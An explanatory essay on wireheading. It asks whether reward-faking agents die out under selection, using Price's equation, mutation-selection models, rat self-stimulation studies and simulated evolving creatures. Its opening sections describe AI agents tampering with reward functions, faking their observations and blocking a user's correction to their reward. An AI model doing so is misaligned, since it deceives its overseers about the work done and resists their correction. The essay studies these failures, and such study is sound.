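# Wireheading and selection: do agents that give themselves maximum reward die out?

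## Reward, fitness and the trivial solution

An agent wireheads when it raises its own reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal is meant to track. The term goes back to experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes. Today it appears mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a designer builds or trains an agent to maximize a number called the reward.

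*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a simple simulated example of wireheading. A planning agent moves around a grid of between 7 and 20 squares a side. It loses a lot of reward when it bumps into a wall and a little when it moves. The grid contains a dispenser, whose location the agent does not know, that gives reward with a fixed probability when the agent walks onto it. The grid also contains a blue tile that, when stepped on, rewrites the agent's reward function so that every state of the grid gives the maximum reward. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed this opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. After that, the dispenser no longer affected their reward, because every square gave the maximum.

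Suppose there are many such agents, some on blue tiles and some still searching for dispensers, and a process copies some agents more than others. Whether the agents on blue tiles die out or take over depends mostly on what that process selects for. They are at a disadvantage if it selects for work done, but they do best if it selects for the reward each agent reports.

### Reward and the ways of faking it

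A reward function is the rule or mechanism that turns states of the world into reward. Textbook models place it outside the agent's reach. In a running system, it is usually a computer program with sensors that supply its input and perhaps a channel for user updates, and a capable agent might tamper with any of these parts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer had in mind.

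*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts the same gap into one line. Call the true value of the present state ř and the reward that reaches the agent r. Then

r = d(ř)

where d stands for whatever happens to the number on the way. In an honest system d changes nothing, so r and ř are equal. If the agent has fixed its reward sensor to report 1 whatever happens, d returns 1 for every ř, and r no longer carries any information about the world.

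Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues classify it by what the agent changes. In their running example, an agent in a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its task is to bring diamonds. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine the reward for a diamond and for a rock. They start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. A user standing in the grid corrects them if the agent passes by, but the agent can also flip each setting itself by standing on it, which is tampering with the reward function. The best plan for an ordinary reward-maximiser is to set both values to +1 and then push every rock and diamond it can find into the goal area.

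In another version of the grid, the reward function is unchanged, but the agent tampers with its inputs. The function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area, and the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view. It fills its view with fakes, walks to the goal area and collects the reward for diamonds that are not there. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and so stops driving.

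An agent that tampers with its reward can keep working. The agent with the flipped settings can raise them no higher than +1, so it still has to push things about to earn reward, and some of what it pushes is diamonds. The agent with the taped lens, however, has impaired the observations it uses to act. Everitt and colleagues note that this somewhat reduces the incentive to fake inputs when the agent and its reward function share the same observations, but not when each has its own. These kinds of wireheaders probably differ a good deal in how well they still do anything useful, which matters for their survival.

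The extreme case is the trivial solution, a way to get the highest score without doing any of the task. The standard example is a reward function that returns its maximum for every state, and the blue tile installs this function.

Reward hacking is the wider class, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that the designer did not intend, with or without tampering. Majha and colleagues describe a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling one spot to collect a stray reward repeatedly instead of heading for the finish line. The scoring had not been changed, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement, and points out that the remedies differ. A better-written objective would help with the boat, while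 wireheading calls for a system in which the agent does not control its reward signal.

Writers disagree about what counts as wireheading. Majha and colleagues treat wireheading and the boat's kind of exploit as separate classes, and count faked observations and even faked beliefs as wireheading. Other writers use the word only for interference with the reward function or its output. The broad sense is more useful here because, if a process copies agents according to their reward, a false reward will distort the copying no matter which part of the system produced it. Wireheading in this sense overlaps almost entirely with reward tampering, but an agent that blocks a user's correction to its reward function is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, even if its reward never rises.

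### Two claims about an attractor

An attractor is a state that a learner or a population moves towards and then stays in. The trivial solution looks like an attractor, but "trivial attractor" is not an established term, and it conflates a claim about a single learner with a claim about a population.

The claim about the learner is that an agent which maximises reward and can reach the lever will adopt the trivial solution and keep to it. The blue tile supports this claim, as does an earlier demonstration on the same software. In that demonstration, described in *AIXIjs* (2017), a tile replaces every reward with the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, roughly 10¹⁶, which is more than any dispenser can give. *AIXIjs* calls wireheading "almost by definition" the rational choice for a reward-maximiser.

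Still, the agent has to be able to work out what the tile does, which the weaker planners in the grid could not always do. Whether it seeks the tile also depends on how it evaluates plans. An ordinary reward-maximiser judges a plan by the reward it will receive later, from whatever reward function is then in place. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative agent that judges the plan by its current reward function. If the altered function gives the maximum reward but no diamonds have arrived, this agent rates that future the same as any other without diamonds, so the higher reward gives it no reason to go near the tile.

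It is easier to establish that an agent stays at maximum reward once it gets there. Everitt and colleagues observe in passing that once every state gives the maximum reward, the agent has nothing left to gain by tampering. By the same reasoning, it has nothing to gain by undoing the tampering. Over a fixed number of steps, every plan yields the same total, so reward gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another. It might sit still, wander or carry on with its old routine.

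The grid contains one agent, which nobody copies, so none of this bears on the population claim that the share of agents at the trivial solution will grow. That claim depends on fitness, meaning how many copies or descendants an agent leaves, whatever its reward. It also depends on the selection criterion, the quantity that determines which agents a breeder, a market or a training procedure copies, keeps or reinforces. The criterion may be the reward or something unrelated to it, so an agent with a reward of 10¹⁶ can still leave no descendants.

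### Selection in one equation

The most general account of selection is an equation due to George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets it out for any two collections of things, which he calls parents and offspring, provided that each offspring belongs to one parent. Let z be some characteristic that one can express as a number. Let w be a parent's relative fitness: the share of the offspring that descend from it, divided by its own share among the parents. An agent with w = 2 doubles its share, and the average of w over the whole population is always 1. Let Δz be the difference between a parent's offspring and the parent itself. Then the change in the average of z from one generation to the next is

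change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

where Cov is the covariance and E the average over the parents.

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if agents with more of the characteristic leave more descendants, and negative if they leave fewer. The other term, the transmission term, is the change due to offspring differing from their parents, with each parent weighted by its fitness. The equation follows from subtracting the parents' average, E(z), from the offspring's average, E(w(z + Δz)). Because w averages 1, E(z) equals E(w)E(z), so the difference is E(wz) − E(w)E(z) + E(w Δz). The first two terms are the covariance of w and z.

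The equation does not depend on biology or on any assumption about how agents behave. Some critics have called it empty for that reason. Gardner agrees that it is an identity and not a prediction, but argues that it is useful because it defines selection in general. That is a fair defence, but the fitness values still have to come from somewhere else, and any substantive conclusion depends on them.

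For wireheading, let z be 1 for a wireheader and 0 for an agent that still works. The average of z is then the wireheaders' share of the population, p, and the selection term becomes

p(1 − p) × (relative fitness of wireheaders − relative fitness of workers).

Reward does not appear in this expression, so it can affect the outcome only through fitness. Whether it does depends on the copying process. The factor p(1 − p) is zero when nobody wireheads and when everybody does, so selection can neither create the first wireheader nor bring back workers once none are left.

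### The same population under two criteria

Suppose 10% of the agents in a population are wireheaders. We also assume for now that every offspring is just like its parent, so the transmission term is zero.

Suppose agents are copied in proportion to the real work they do, and wireheaders, who make up 10% of the population, do half as much as workers (0.5 against 1.0). The average amount of work is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.95, so the wireheaders' share of the next generation is 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%.

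Now suppose the process selects agents in proportion to the reward they show. A worker earns 1, and a wireheader has set its own reward to 10. If wireheaders are 10% of the population, the average reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and their share in the next generation is 1 / 1.9, or 52.6%. The agents are the same as before, and the wireheaders do no more work.

| Generation | Wireheaders' share if copying follows work | Wireheaders' share if copying follows reward |
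|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 99.1% |

These numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic. They affect how fast the ratio of wireheaders to workers changes in each column, but not the direction, as long as wireheaders work less than workers and report more reward. The ratio halves every generation in the work column and grows tenfold in the reward column because the fake reward was set at 10.

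A copying process may also score each agent by a weighted average of work and reported reward. With the same figures as before, workers always score 1, and wireheaders overtake them once the weight on reward exceeds 1/19. A process based almost entirely on real work can therefore still favour wireheaders if the reward they falsely report is large enough. If reward is capped at 1, which is what an honest worker earns, wireheaders score lower than workers unless reward is the sole criterion, in which case they draw level. So the outcome depends both on whether a faked reward counts towards copying and on how large it can get.

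### Entry and cost

So far every wireheader has had a wireheading parent. But if the claim about single learners is even partly right, workers will keep discovering the lever, and new wireheaders will appear in each generation however few offspring the existing ones leave. The entry rate, m, is the share of workers' offspring that become wireheaders. A worker has fitness 1 and a wireheader has fitness 1 − s, where s is the fitness a wireheader loses compared with a worker.

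Population geneticists have studied this problem for a long time, with harmful mutations in the place of wireheading. Musso (2011), in *On a mathematical relation between the Eigen model and the asexual Wright-Fisher model*, gives the version with separate generations, in which selection acts first, mutation follows, and no mutant ever changes back. In terms of workers and wireheaders,

workers' share in the next generation = (1 − p)(1 − m) / (1 − sp).

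The denominator is the average fitness of the population. The workers' share holds steady when the denominator equals 1 − m, which gives

p = m/s.

With an entry rate of 1%, and wireheaders half as fit as workers, wireheaders settle at 2% of the population rather than dying out. In Price's equation, selection at that level removes 0.99 percentage points of wireheaders in each generation, and the transmission term, which is now positive because some workers have wireheading offspring, adds 0.99 points back. If wireheaders start at 10%, selection removes 4.7 points in the first generation and transmission adds back 0.9, so their share falls towards 2%. These figures are also only illustrative.

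If m is at least as large as s, the balance fails and the workers disappear. The result is the same in continuous time. In *A probabilistic view on the deterministic mutation-selection equation*, Baake, Cordero and Hummel (2017) find that the less fit type has a stable share of m/s when m is below s, and of 100% otherwise. Geneticists call the point where m equals s the error threshold, and Baake and colleagues write that beyond it "selection ceases to operate".

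Their analysis also gives the population claim an exact meaning. A population made up entirely of wireheaders stays that way at any entry rate, because wireheaders never become workers again. Below the threshold, however, this state is unstable, and if any workers are added, the share of wireheaders falls to m/s. Populations that start with some workers move toward all wireheaders only when the entry rate is at or above the threshold. These results assume an infinite population. In a finite one with no way back, chance will eventually remove the last worker even below the threshold, although this can take an extremely long time if there are many agents and wireheading reduces fitness substantially.

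Whether wireheading can be reversed depends on how it arose. An agent that has set its own reward to the maximum has no reason to restore it, but if the trait sits in inherited code, a random change may well undo it. Baake and colleagues cover this second case, in which even a modest rate of change from wireheader back to worker makes a large difference near the threshold. If the total rate of change equals the cost and one change in ten produces a worker, their formula puts wireheaders at about 68% of the population. Without changes back to workers, wireheaders would have taken over the whole population.

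The ratio m/s implies that wireheading is more common when it lowers fitness less. If it lowers fitness by 2% instead of 50%, the same 1% entry rate leaves half of the population wireheaded. The agent that flips a setting and then goes on pushing diamonds along with the rocks may be an example. Wireheaders persist even if they leave no descendants, because strict selection on which agents reproduce can leave unchanged how easily each new agent finds the lever. In that case s is 1 and their share is m. With an entry rate of 90%, nine in ten agents would be wireheaders in every generation, all of them children of the previous generation's remaining tenth.

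The formula treats m and s as constants, but they may vary. An agent that wireheads only after it has been copied may lose almost no fitness. Capable agents may discover how to wirehead more often than less capable ones, so that selection for capability raises the entry rate. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) argues that when AI systems design their own successors, change from parent to offspring is strongly directed rather than the result of small random mutations. This removes the steady balance that these equations assume.

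The same three questions apply whether the agent is a rat, an evolving program or a language model. Who or what sets the reward, and can the agent tamper with it? What determines which agents leave copies? Does a faked reward count toward that selection?

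## Animals that can stimulate their own reward

An animal's genes build its reward system, and the animal passes those genes on by raising offspring. A faked reward does not help it do so, and may greatly hinder it if the faking takes time away from food, mates or young. The most famous evidence comes from experiments on rats with wires in their brains, which show a good deal about how a faked reward affects a single animal but little about selection.

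### The rat at the lever

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University in Montreal. They wanted to stimulate the midbrain, but Olds had little practice at the surgery, and Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that the electrode in his first rat ended up much too far forward. Olds turned on the current whenever the rat reached a particular corner of a table, and it kept going back there. When he stimulated the rat at a different spot on the table instead, it came to prefer that spot.

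In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats press a large lever that sent current through an electrode in their brains. The rats got nothing else for pressing it. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour, and the experimenters recorded whether the rat pressed it at least once in each 30-second interval.

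The results depended heavily on the electrode's location. A study guide, SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, lists them for all 15 rats. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. They pressed the lever in 75–92% of intervals when it delivered current and in 6–21% when it did not. A rat with its electrode in the caudate, another forebrain structure, pressed in 4% of intervals either way. Two rats with electrodes in part of the midbrain never pressed while the current was on but pressed in 21–31% of intervals once it was off, so they were probably avoiding the current.

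*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. When pressing brought no reward, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay where the rat stood to look out of the box, and five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding electrode, the rate was at least 200 an hour, and it reached about 5,000 at the back of the hypothalamus and 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. Rats also crossed a floor that shocked their feet to get more stimulation, and they tolerated far more pain for it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would for a meal.

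Some of these animals never seemed to get enough stimulation. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain pressed less persistently. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had the lever for only an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in the whole day when it had the lever for 24 hours.

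### Stimulation against food

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, made rats choose between brain stimulation and food. Their study is the usual source for the claim that rats will starve for stimulation, but its conditions were unusual. Shizgal, in *On the neural computation of utility*, a review of this research, explains that the rats gave up their only opportunity of the day to eat. A rat with constant access to food could press for stimulation for a few hours and eat later, but these rats had to wait until the next day, and would starve if they made the same choice every day.

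Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, looked at why this happens. After 23½ hours without water, 16 rats spent half an hour in a box with a water lever on one wall and a stimulation lever on the opposite wall. The test was repeated daily for four days, and later for another four days with food instead of water. Eight rats almost completely neglected both the water and the food. The other eight kept eating and drinking at a steady rate.

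One explanation was that the current mimicked the signal of a full stomach. To test this, Rossi and Stutz recorded when each rat had stimulated itself, then later delivered the same pattern of current without the rat having to press for it, with only the food or water lever working. The rats did not significantly reduce their pressing for food or water. Evidently they had still been hungry or thirsty when they stimulated themselves, but had preferred the current to eating or drinking.

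Shizgal's own experiments with Kent Conover support the same conclusion. Rats chose a sugar solution over weak stimulation, even stimulation they would work for when there was no sugar, but always chose stimulation once it was strong enough. Depleting the rats of sodium made salt water, but not stimulation, much more valuable to them. Filling their guts with sugar solution made more sugar unattractive but had little or no effect on the value of stimulation. Shizgal infers that the electrode acts after the stage at which the brain adjusts a reward's value to the body's needs. That would explain why stimulation can stay rewarding long after food would have lost its appeal.

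*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) reports on rats stimulated for up to six weeks in the medial forebrain bundle, the tract used in most of the self-starvation studies. They lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight. The paper claims to refute the idea that the rewarding effect overrides the need to eat, but these rats did not control the current, so they never had to choose between it and food. The result fits with Rossi and Stutz's playback test. Stimulation seems to do harm mostly because animals give up other activities, such as eating, to get it, and a rat that doesn't have to do anything to get it can keep eating.

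### Why the electrode says little about selection

The starving rat is not a case of selection against wireheaders, because rats do not inherit electrodes. Even the pups of a rat that pressed most often would have been born without them, so the share of wireheaders in the next generation would have depended entirely on how many rats the experimenters implanted.

Selection needs differences that parents pass on. A rat could inherit a tendency to keep pressing the lever instead of eating, but these experiments were not designed to measure that. In Rossi and Stutz's study, all eight rats that starved themselves had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle or in an area of the midbrain where its fibres converge, while none of the other rats had one in the bundle. The difference between starving and eating therefore matched the position of the electrode, and there was no sign that some rats were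 inherently better at resisting the lever.

No ancestor of these rats had encountered an electrode either, so resistance had no opportunity to evolve. Macmillan's textbook chapter *12-6 Reward* similarly says that evolution would not have prepared the brain for drugs. This is safe to say of electrodes but much less obvious for drugs, since some drugs are far older than people.

### Is it selection, or can animals just not do it?

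Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, argues that wireheading is maladaptive. Reward signals exist to motivate behaviour that increases fitness, so an animal that can fake these signals will spend its effort doing so. A drug addict who cares more about the next dose than about food, sex or power is less likely to have descendants.

He then asks whether wireheading is rare because selection keeps removing wireheaders or because few animals wirehead in the first place. He is not confident, but leans towards thinking that it would be uncommon even without selection. Simple animals do not know how to fake a reward and can only find a way by accident, as they might find a drug. Animals whose rewards depend on beliefs cannot change those beliefs at will. For example, an animal running from a predator cannot make itself feel safe by deciding that it is on a beach. People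 who understand how to fool themselves may not want to, because they care about their children and friends as well as their own happiness, and judge the choice by their current values.

The two explanations are hard to separate because selection may have shaped the features that make faking difficult. Tomasik says that many possible rewards arose during evolution and those that best matched fitness survived, a process researchers have also simulated. Boredom is a good candidate for such a feature. Tomasik notes that a learner without boredom or diminishing returns could exploit one source of reward until it died of exhaustion. An animal that tires of any single pleasure has some protection, even against levers its ancestors never encountered. The electrode in the hypothalamus is so effective partly because it bypasses this protection.

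Tomasik also makes the testable prediction that if a drug is common enough in an animal's surroundings, evolution will eventually favour animals that do not find it very rewarding.

Resistance spreads faster when more animals get hooked. Suppose that a fraction e of susceptible animals get hooked on the drug in each generation, and that each of those loses a fraction s of its fitness. The average fitness of susceptible animals is then 1 − es, compared with 1 for resistant animals. If s is one half and offspring inherit resistance from a single parent, a resistant variant takes about 1,800 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99% when 1% of susceptible animals get hooked, and about 32 when half do.

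These numbers are illustrative and leave out any fitness lost through resistance itself. An animal that enjoys drugs less because it enjoys everything less may also be less motivated to eat. If resistance reduces fitness by more than es, it will not spread, and the population will stay susceptible however harmful the drug is to the few that find it. The drug may also reduce fitness only slightly even when it does great harm to health. For example, people who die of smoking at 65 have usually already had all their children.

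### Alcohol and the genes that make it unpleasant

Alcohol is probably the best test in humans, since people have brewed it for thousands of years and the relevant genes are well known. One enzyme turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and a second enzyme clears the acetaldehyde. Many people in East Asia carry a variant of the gene ADH1B that speeds up the first step, a variant of ALDH2 that slows the second, or both. The ALDH2 variant in particular lets acetaldehyde build up, so carriers flush and feel sick after drinking. Each variant lowers the risk of alcohol dependence.

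*The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations and expansion of rice domestication in history* (Peng et al., 2010) found that the ADH1B variant is more common in populations that have grown rice for longer. It proposed that rice made fermented drinks available and that the variant spread because it protected people from the harm of drinking them. This looks a lot like what Tomasik predicted.

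The genetic evidence that selection favoured the variant is stronger than the evidence that drunkenness was the reason. Farming also changed diets, diseases and population sizes, and any of these changes could have produced the same geographic pattern. A rival hypothesis is that acetaldehyde protected carriers against parasites. Peng and colleagues' explanation also requires that early farmers drank enough to have noticeably fewer surviving children, which is hard to establish now.

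Even if their explanation is right, the variants add a punishment soon after the drink rather than altering the reward system, and they do not protect against opium or cocaine. This change is narrower than finding drugs less rewarding in general, but it is perhaps the kind we should expect, because it does not reduce the animal's enjoyment of food and sex.

A population exposed to alcohol for a long time can also evolve to tolerate it, rather than to find it less attractive. In *Hominids adapted to metabolize ethanol long before human-directed fermentation*, Carrigan and colleagues (2015) reconstructed ancient versions of a digestive enzyme and found that a single mutation, roughly 10 million years ago, made it about 40 times better at breaking down alcohol. They connect this change with ancestors who spent more time on the ground, where they would have found fallen, fermenting fruit. If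 so, selection made alcohol safer to consume, which reduced the pressure to evolve a weaker attraction to it. Tomasik's prediction assumes that the drug stays harmful, which may not hold if a population evolves tolerance.

### Did drugs hijack the reward system?

Tomasik's view of addiction is close to the standard evolutionary one. Nesse and Berridge (1997), in *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective*, argue that pure drugs, and direct ways of taking them such as injection, are new in human history. Such drugs act directly on old brain mechanisms and give a false signal that something good for fitness has happened, which is essentially wireheading. Laboratory work gives this comparison some support. Shizgal notes that cocaine, amphetamine, heroin, cannabis and nicotine all strengthen the rewarding effect of brain stimulation, which suggests that drugs and electrodes act on some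 of the same circuits.

In *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008) dispute a central assumption of this account, that the reward system evolved in a drug-free past and so without protection from drugs. Many popular drugs are toxins that plants evolved to deter animals from eating them, or close relatives of those toxins. Nicotine, for example, poisons insects. Human liver enzymes show signs of long exposure to such compounds, which is their evidence against a drug-free past. Sullivan and colleagues find it paradoxical that a chemical that evolved to punish the eater should be rewarding.

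One way to resolve the paradox is that people seek out small doses because the toxins harm their parasites more than they harm the people themselves. *Tobacco use vs. helminths in Congo basin hunter-gatherers* (Roulette et al., 2014) found that Aka men with more traces of nicotine in their bodies had fewer intestinal worms. This correlation is suggestive at best. The hypothesis also explains tobacco use better than alcohol use, since alcohol comes from yeast, and it does not explain very well why laboratory rats press levers for cocaine.

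Dudley (2000), in *Evolutionary Origins of Human Alcoholism in Primate Frugivory*, proposes a third account, specific to alcohol, in which its smell led our fruit-eating ancestors to ripe fruit, so an attraction to it was useful until people learned to make strong drink. Milton (2004), in *Ferment in the Family Tree*, objects that wild primates generally prefer fruit that is ripe but not yet fermenting, and sees human drinking as mainly cultural.

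The disagreement matters here because the accounts imply different values of s. If drugs are false signals with no benefit, then using them lowers fitness, and selection should work against the attraction. If moderate use once killed worms or led to food, selection may have favored the attraction, and only the recent, concentrated forms count as wireheading. The evidence does not settle which account is right, and the answer may well differ from drug to drug.

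### Beetles, toads and a butterfly

Rewards other than drugs can also lead animals astray. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when the environment changes quickly and a cue that used to lead animals to good choices now leads them to bad ones. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes the standard example, in which male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. The males persisted, and ants attacked one while it was on the glass.

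The beetle resembles the agent that sees fake diamonds, except that someone else put the fakes there. This difference matters little for selection, because both pursue a reward that no longer brings what it used to. Gwynne and Rentz's note is about behaviour, however, and does not establish whether the beetle population shrank or the males became more discriminating.

Cane toads provide better evidence on that point. People brought these poisonous toads to Australia in 1935, and native predators that were used to eating frogs died from eating them. *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator* (Phillips and Shine, 2006) compared black snakes from areas with and without toads. Snakes from the toad areas were more resistant to the poison and less willing to eat toads. The experimenters could not produce either difference by training snakes or giving them small doses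 of the poison, so both were probably inherited. They had arisen in fewer than 23 snake generations.

Northern quolls, small marsupial predators, fared much worse and disappeared from large areas as the toads spread. A few populations in Queensland survived. Kelly and Phillips (2019), in *Targeted gene flow and rapid adaptation in an endangered marsupial*, crossed quolls from these populations with quolls that had never met a toad, and the hybrid young also tended to leave toads alone. So the species did have some heritable caution toward toads, but in most places it was too rare or came too late for the population to survive.

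Adaptation can also lead a population into a trap. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*, followed a butterfly population in a Nevada meadow where cattle ranching had introduced a foreign plantain. Caterpillars survived better on the plantain than on the native host, and the butterflies evolved to lay their eggs only on it. In 2005 the ranchers removed their cattle. Grass grew up around the plantain and cooled the caterpillars, and the population died out. Preferring the plantain had increased the butterflies' fitness for decades, and selection could not adapt them in advance to a change that made the preference harmful.

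How often animals encounter a trap therefore has two opposing effects. A rare trap can persist indefinitely because it catches too few animals for the benefits of resistance to outweigh its drawbacks. A common trap selects strongly for resistance, but it also kills or distracts more of the population, and if it is new, there may be few resistant animals to replace those lost. In both the snakes and the quolls, animals that kept eating toads left fewer descendants. The snakes survived, but many quoll populations died out because they had too few animals that avoided toads.

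## Simulated creatures that inherit their reward functions

Simulated creatures can inherit their entire reward function, whereas a rat's pups do not inherit its electrode. In several artificial worlds, each creature is born with its own rule for what is rewarding and learns from that rule, but how many copies it leaves depends on something else, such as how much food it finds. If a mutation made one creature permanently satisfied, its offspring would be too, and selection could act on the difference. The researchers were mostly studying learning and curiosity rather than wireheading, so some of the conclusions below are inferred from their learning rules, not taken from results they reported.

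### Ackley and Littman's world

In the classic example, *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether creatures could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their world is a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. A creature dies when it runs out of energy or health.

Each creature has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns the creature's sensory input into one number for how good the situation is. The creature inherits this network's weights, which stay fixed for life. The action network takes the same input and outputs a move. The creature inherits only its starting weights, which learning then adjusts. After each move, the creature compares its new evaluation with the previous one. If the number rose, the action network becomes more likely to produce that move in similar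 situations, and if it fell, less likely.

Each creature learns from the reward its evaluation network supplies, with no outside score. It leaves descendants only if it survives and reproduces, so it gains no offspring by evaluating its life highly.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with only one. Their paper included few of the settings needed to repeat the experiment and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each version in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A trial ended when every creature had died, or after 2,000 steps.

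| Creatures | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution alone | 837 |

Learning alone beat evolution alone in the original too. In the last row, evolved creatures did worse than creatures wandering at random, probably because 2,000 steps is too short for evolution to achieve much. The averages also slightly understate how well the best versions did, because 12% of the populations with both learning and evolution were still alive at the cutoff. This is a preprint, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo had to choose many settings themselves, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures.

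The update rule given by Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo depends only on whether a creature's evaluation rises or falls, not on by how much. If a creature inherits an evaluation network that always gives the highest possible number, the update is always zero and the action network keeps the weights it had at birth. A population of such creatures would therefore be the same as the "evolution alone" population in the table, which lasted 22% less time on average than the one that also learned. That comparison is between separate populations, so it does not show how quickly these creatures would decline relative to learners in the same world.

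A high evaluation prevents learning only if it is exactly constant. Learning depends only on whether the evaluation rises or falls, so a network that gives 0.998 in open ground and 0.999 beside a plant teaches a creature to approach plants just as strongly as one that gives 0 and 1. A creature could therefore spend its whole life close to its maximum evaluation and still learn well.

### Searching for the best reward function

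Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the question around and asked which reward function evolution ought to produce. They take a learning agent, a set of environments it might be born into and a fitness function F, which gives a score to the history h of a whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is the one that maximises

E[F(h)]

when the agent learns from it, averaged over the environments. The agent never sees F. It tries to increase its reward, and the experimenters keep whichever reward function led to the most fitness.

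In one experiment, the agent lives in a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary between environments but stay fixed during the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

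Many reward functions that depended on both hunger and thirst beat every one that depended on hunger alone, even though a hunger-only reward is the direct translation of fitness into reward. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither. An agent with these rewards learned to walk back and forth between the food and the water.

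The penalty for thirst had to be close to the right size, which was 0.04 in the best function. Every function that beat the hunger-only ones penalised thirst, but some penalties made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agents stayed watered and neglected to eat. These agents earned a lot of reward but scored poorly because the experimenters counted meals. A reward function can therefore score poorly by being too easy to satisfy, even when it is far from constant.

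The best reward differs from fitness because the learner is limited. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain that a reward for fitness alone would be enough if an agent could learn for long enough in an unchanging world, with a method sure to find the best behaviour. Their agents don't live long enough for that. They cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who hold that a person who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only as many descendants as possible, while anyone else is helped by wanting food and sex as well.

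In another of their experiments, two boxes can hold food, which escapes unless the agent eats it just after opening the box. In one version, no food appears for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The reward function that produced the fittest agents gave −0.05 for ordinary hunger and −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half open. These agents received only negative reward until food appeared, but the small difference led them to practise opening boxes, so they were ready when the food arrived.

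In these experiments, Singh and colleagues test each reward function separately and pick the fittest, so there is no population in which a mutant could spread. The results show the fitness of each kind of agent, but not how often mutation would produce a permanently satisfied one.

### Why a constant reward teaches nothing

Most of the agents described by Singh and colleagues use Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

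Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, the maximum is over the actions b available in the new state, and γ, which is 0.99 in these experiments, makes later rewards count for slightly less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one.

Suppose the reward is 1 in every state. Eating brings 1 now and 1 at every later step, so its true value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Walking into a wall brings the same rewards, so its value is also 100. Once the estimates have settled, every action in every state has the same value, and the agent has no reason to prefer food to a wall. A constant reward of 0 produces the same tie, at 0. Singh and colleagues point out that adding a constant to a reward function never changes which behaviour is best, so an agent that has finished learning has no more reason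 to prefer one action to another when the reward is always 1 than when it is always 0.

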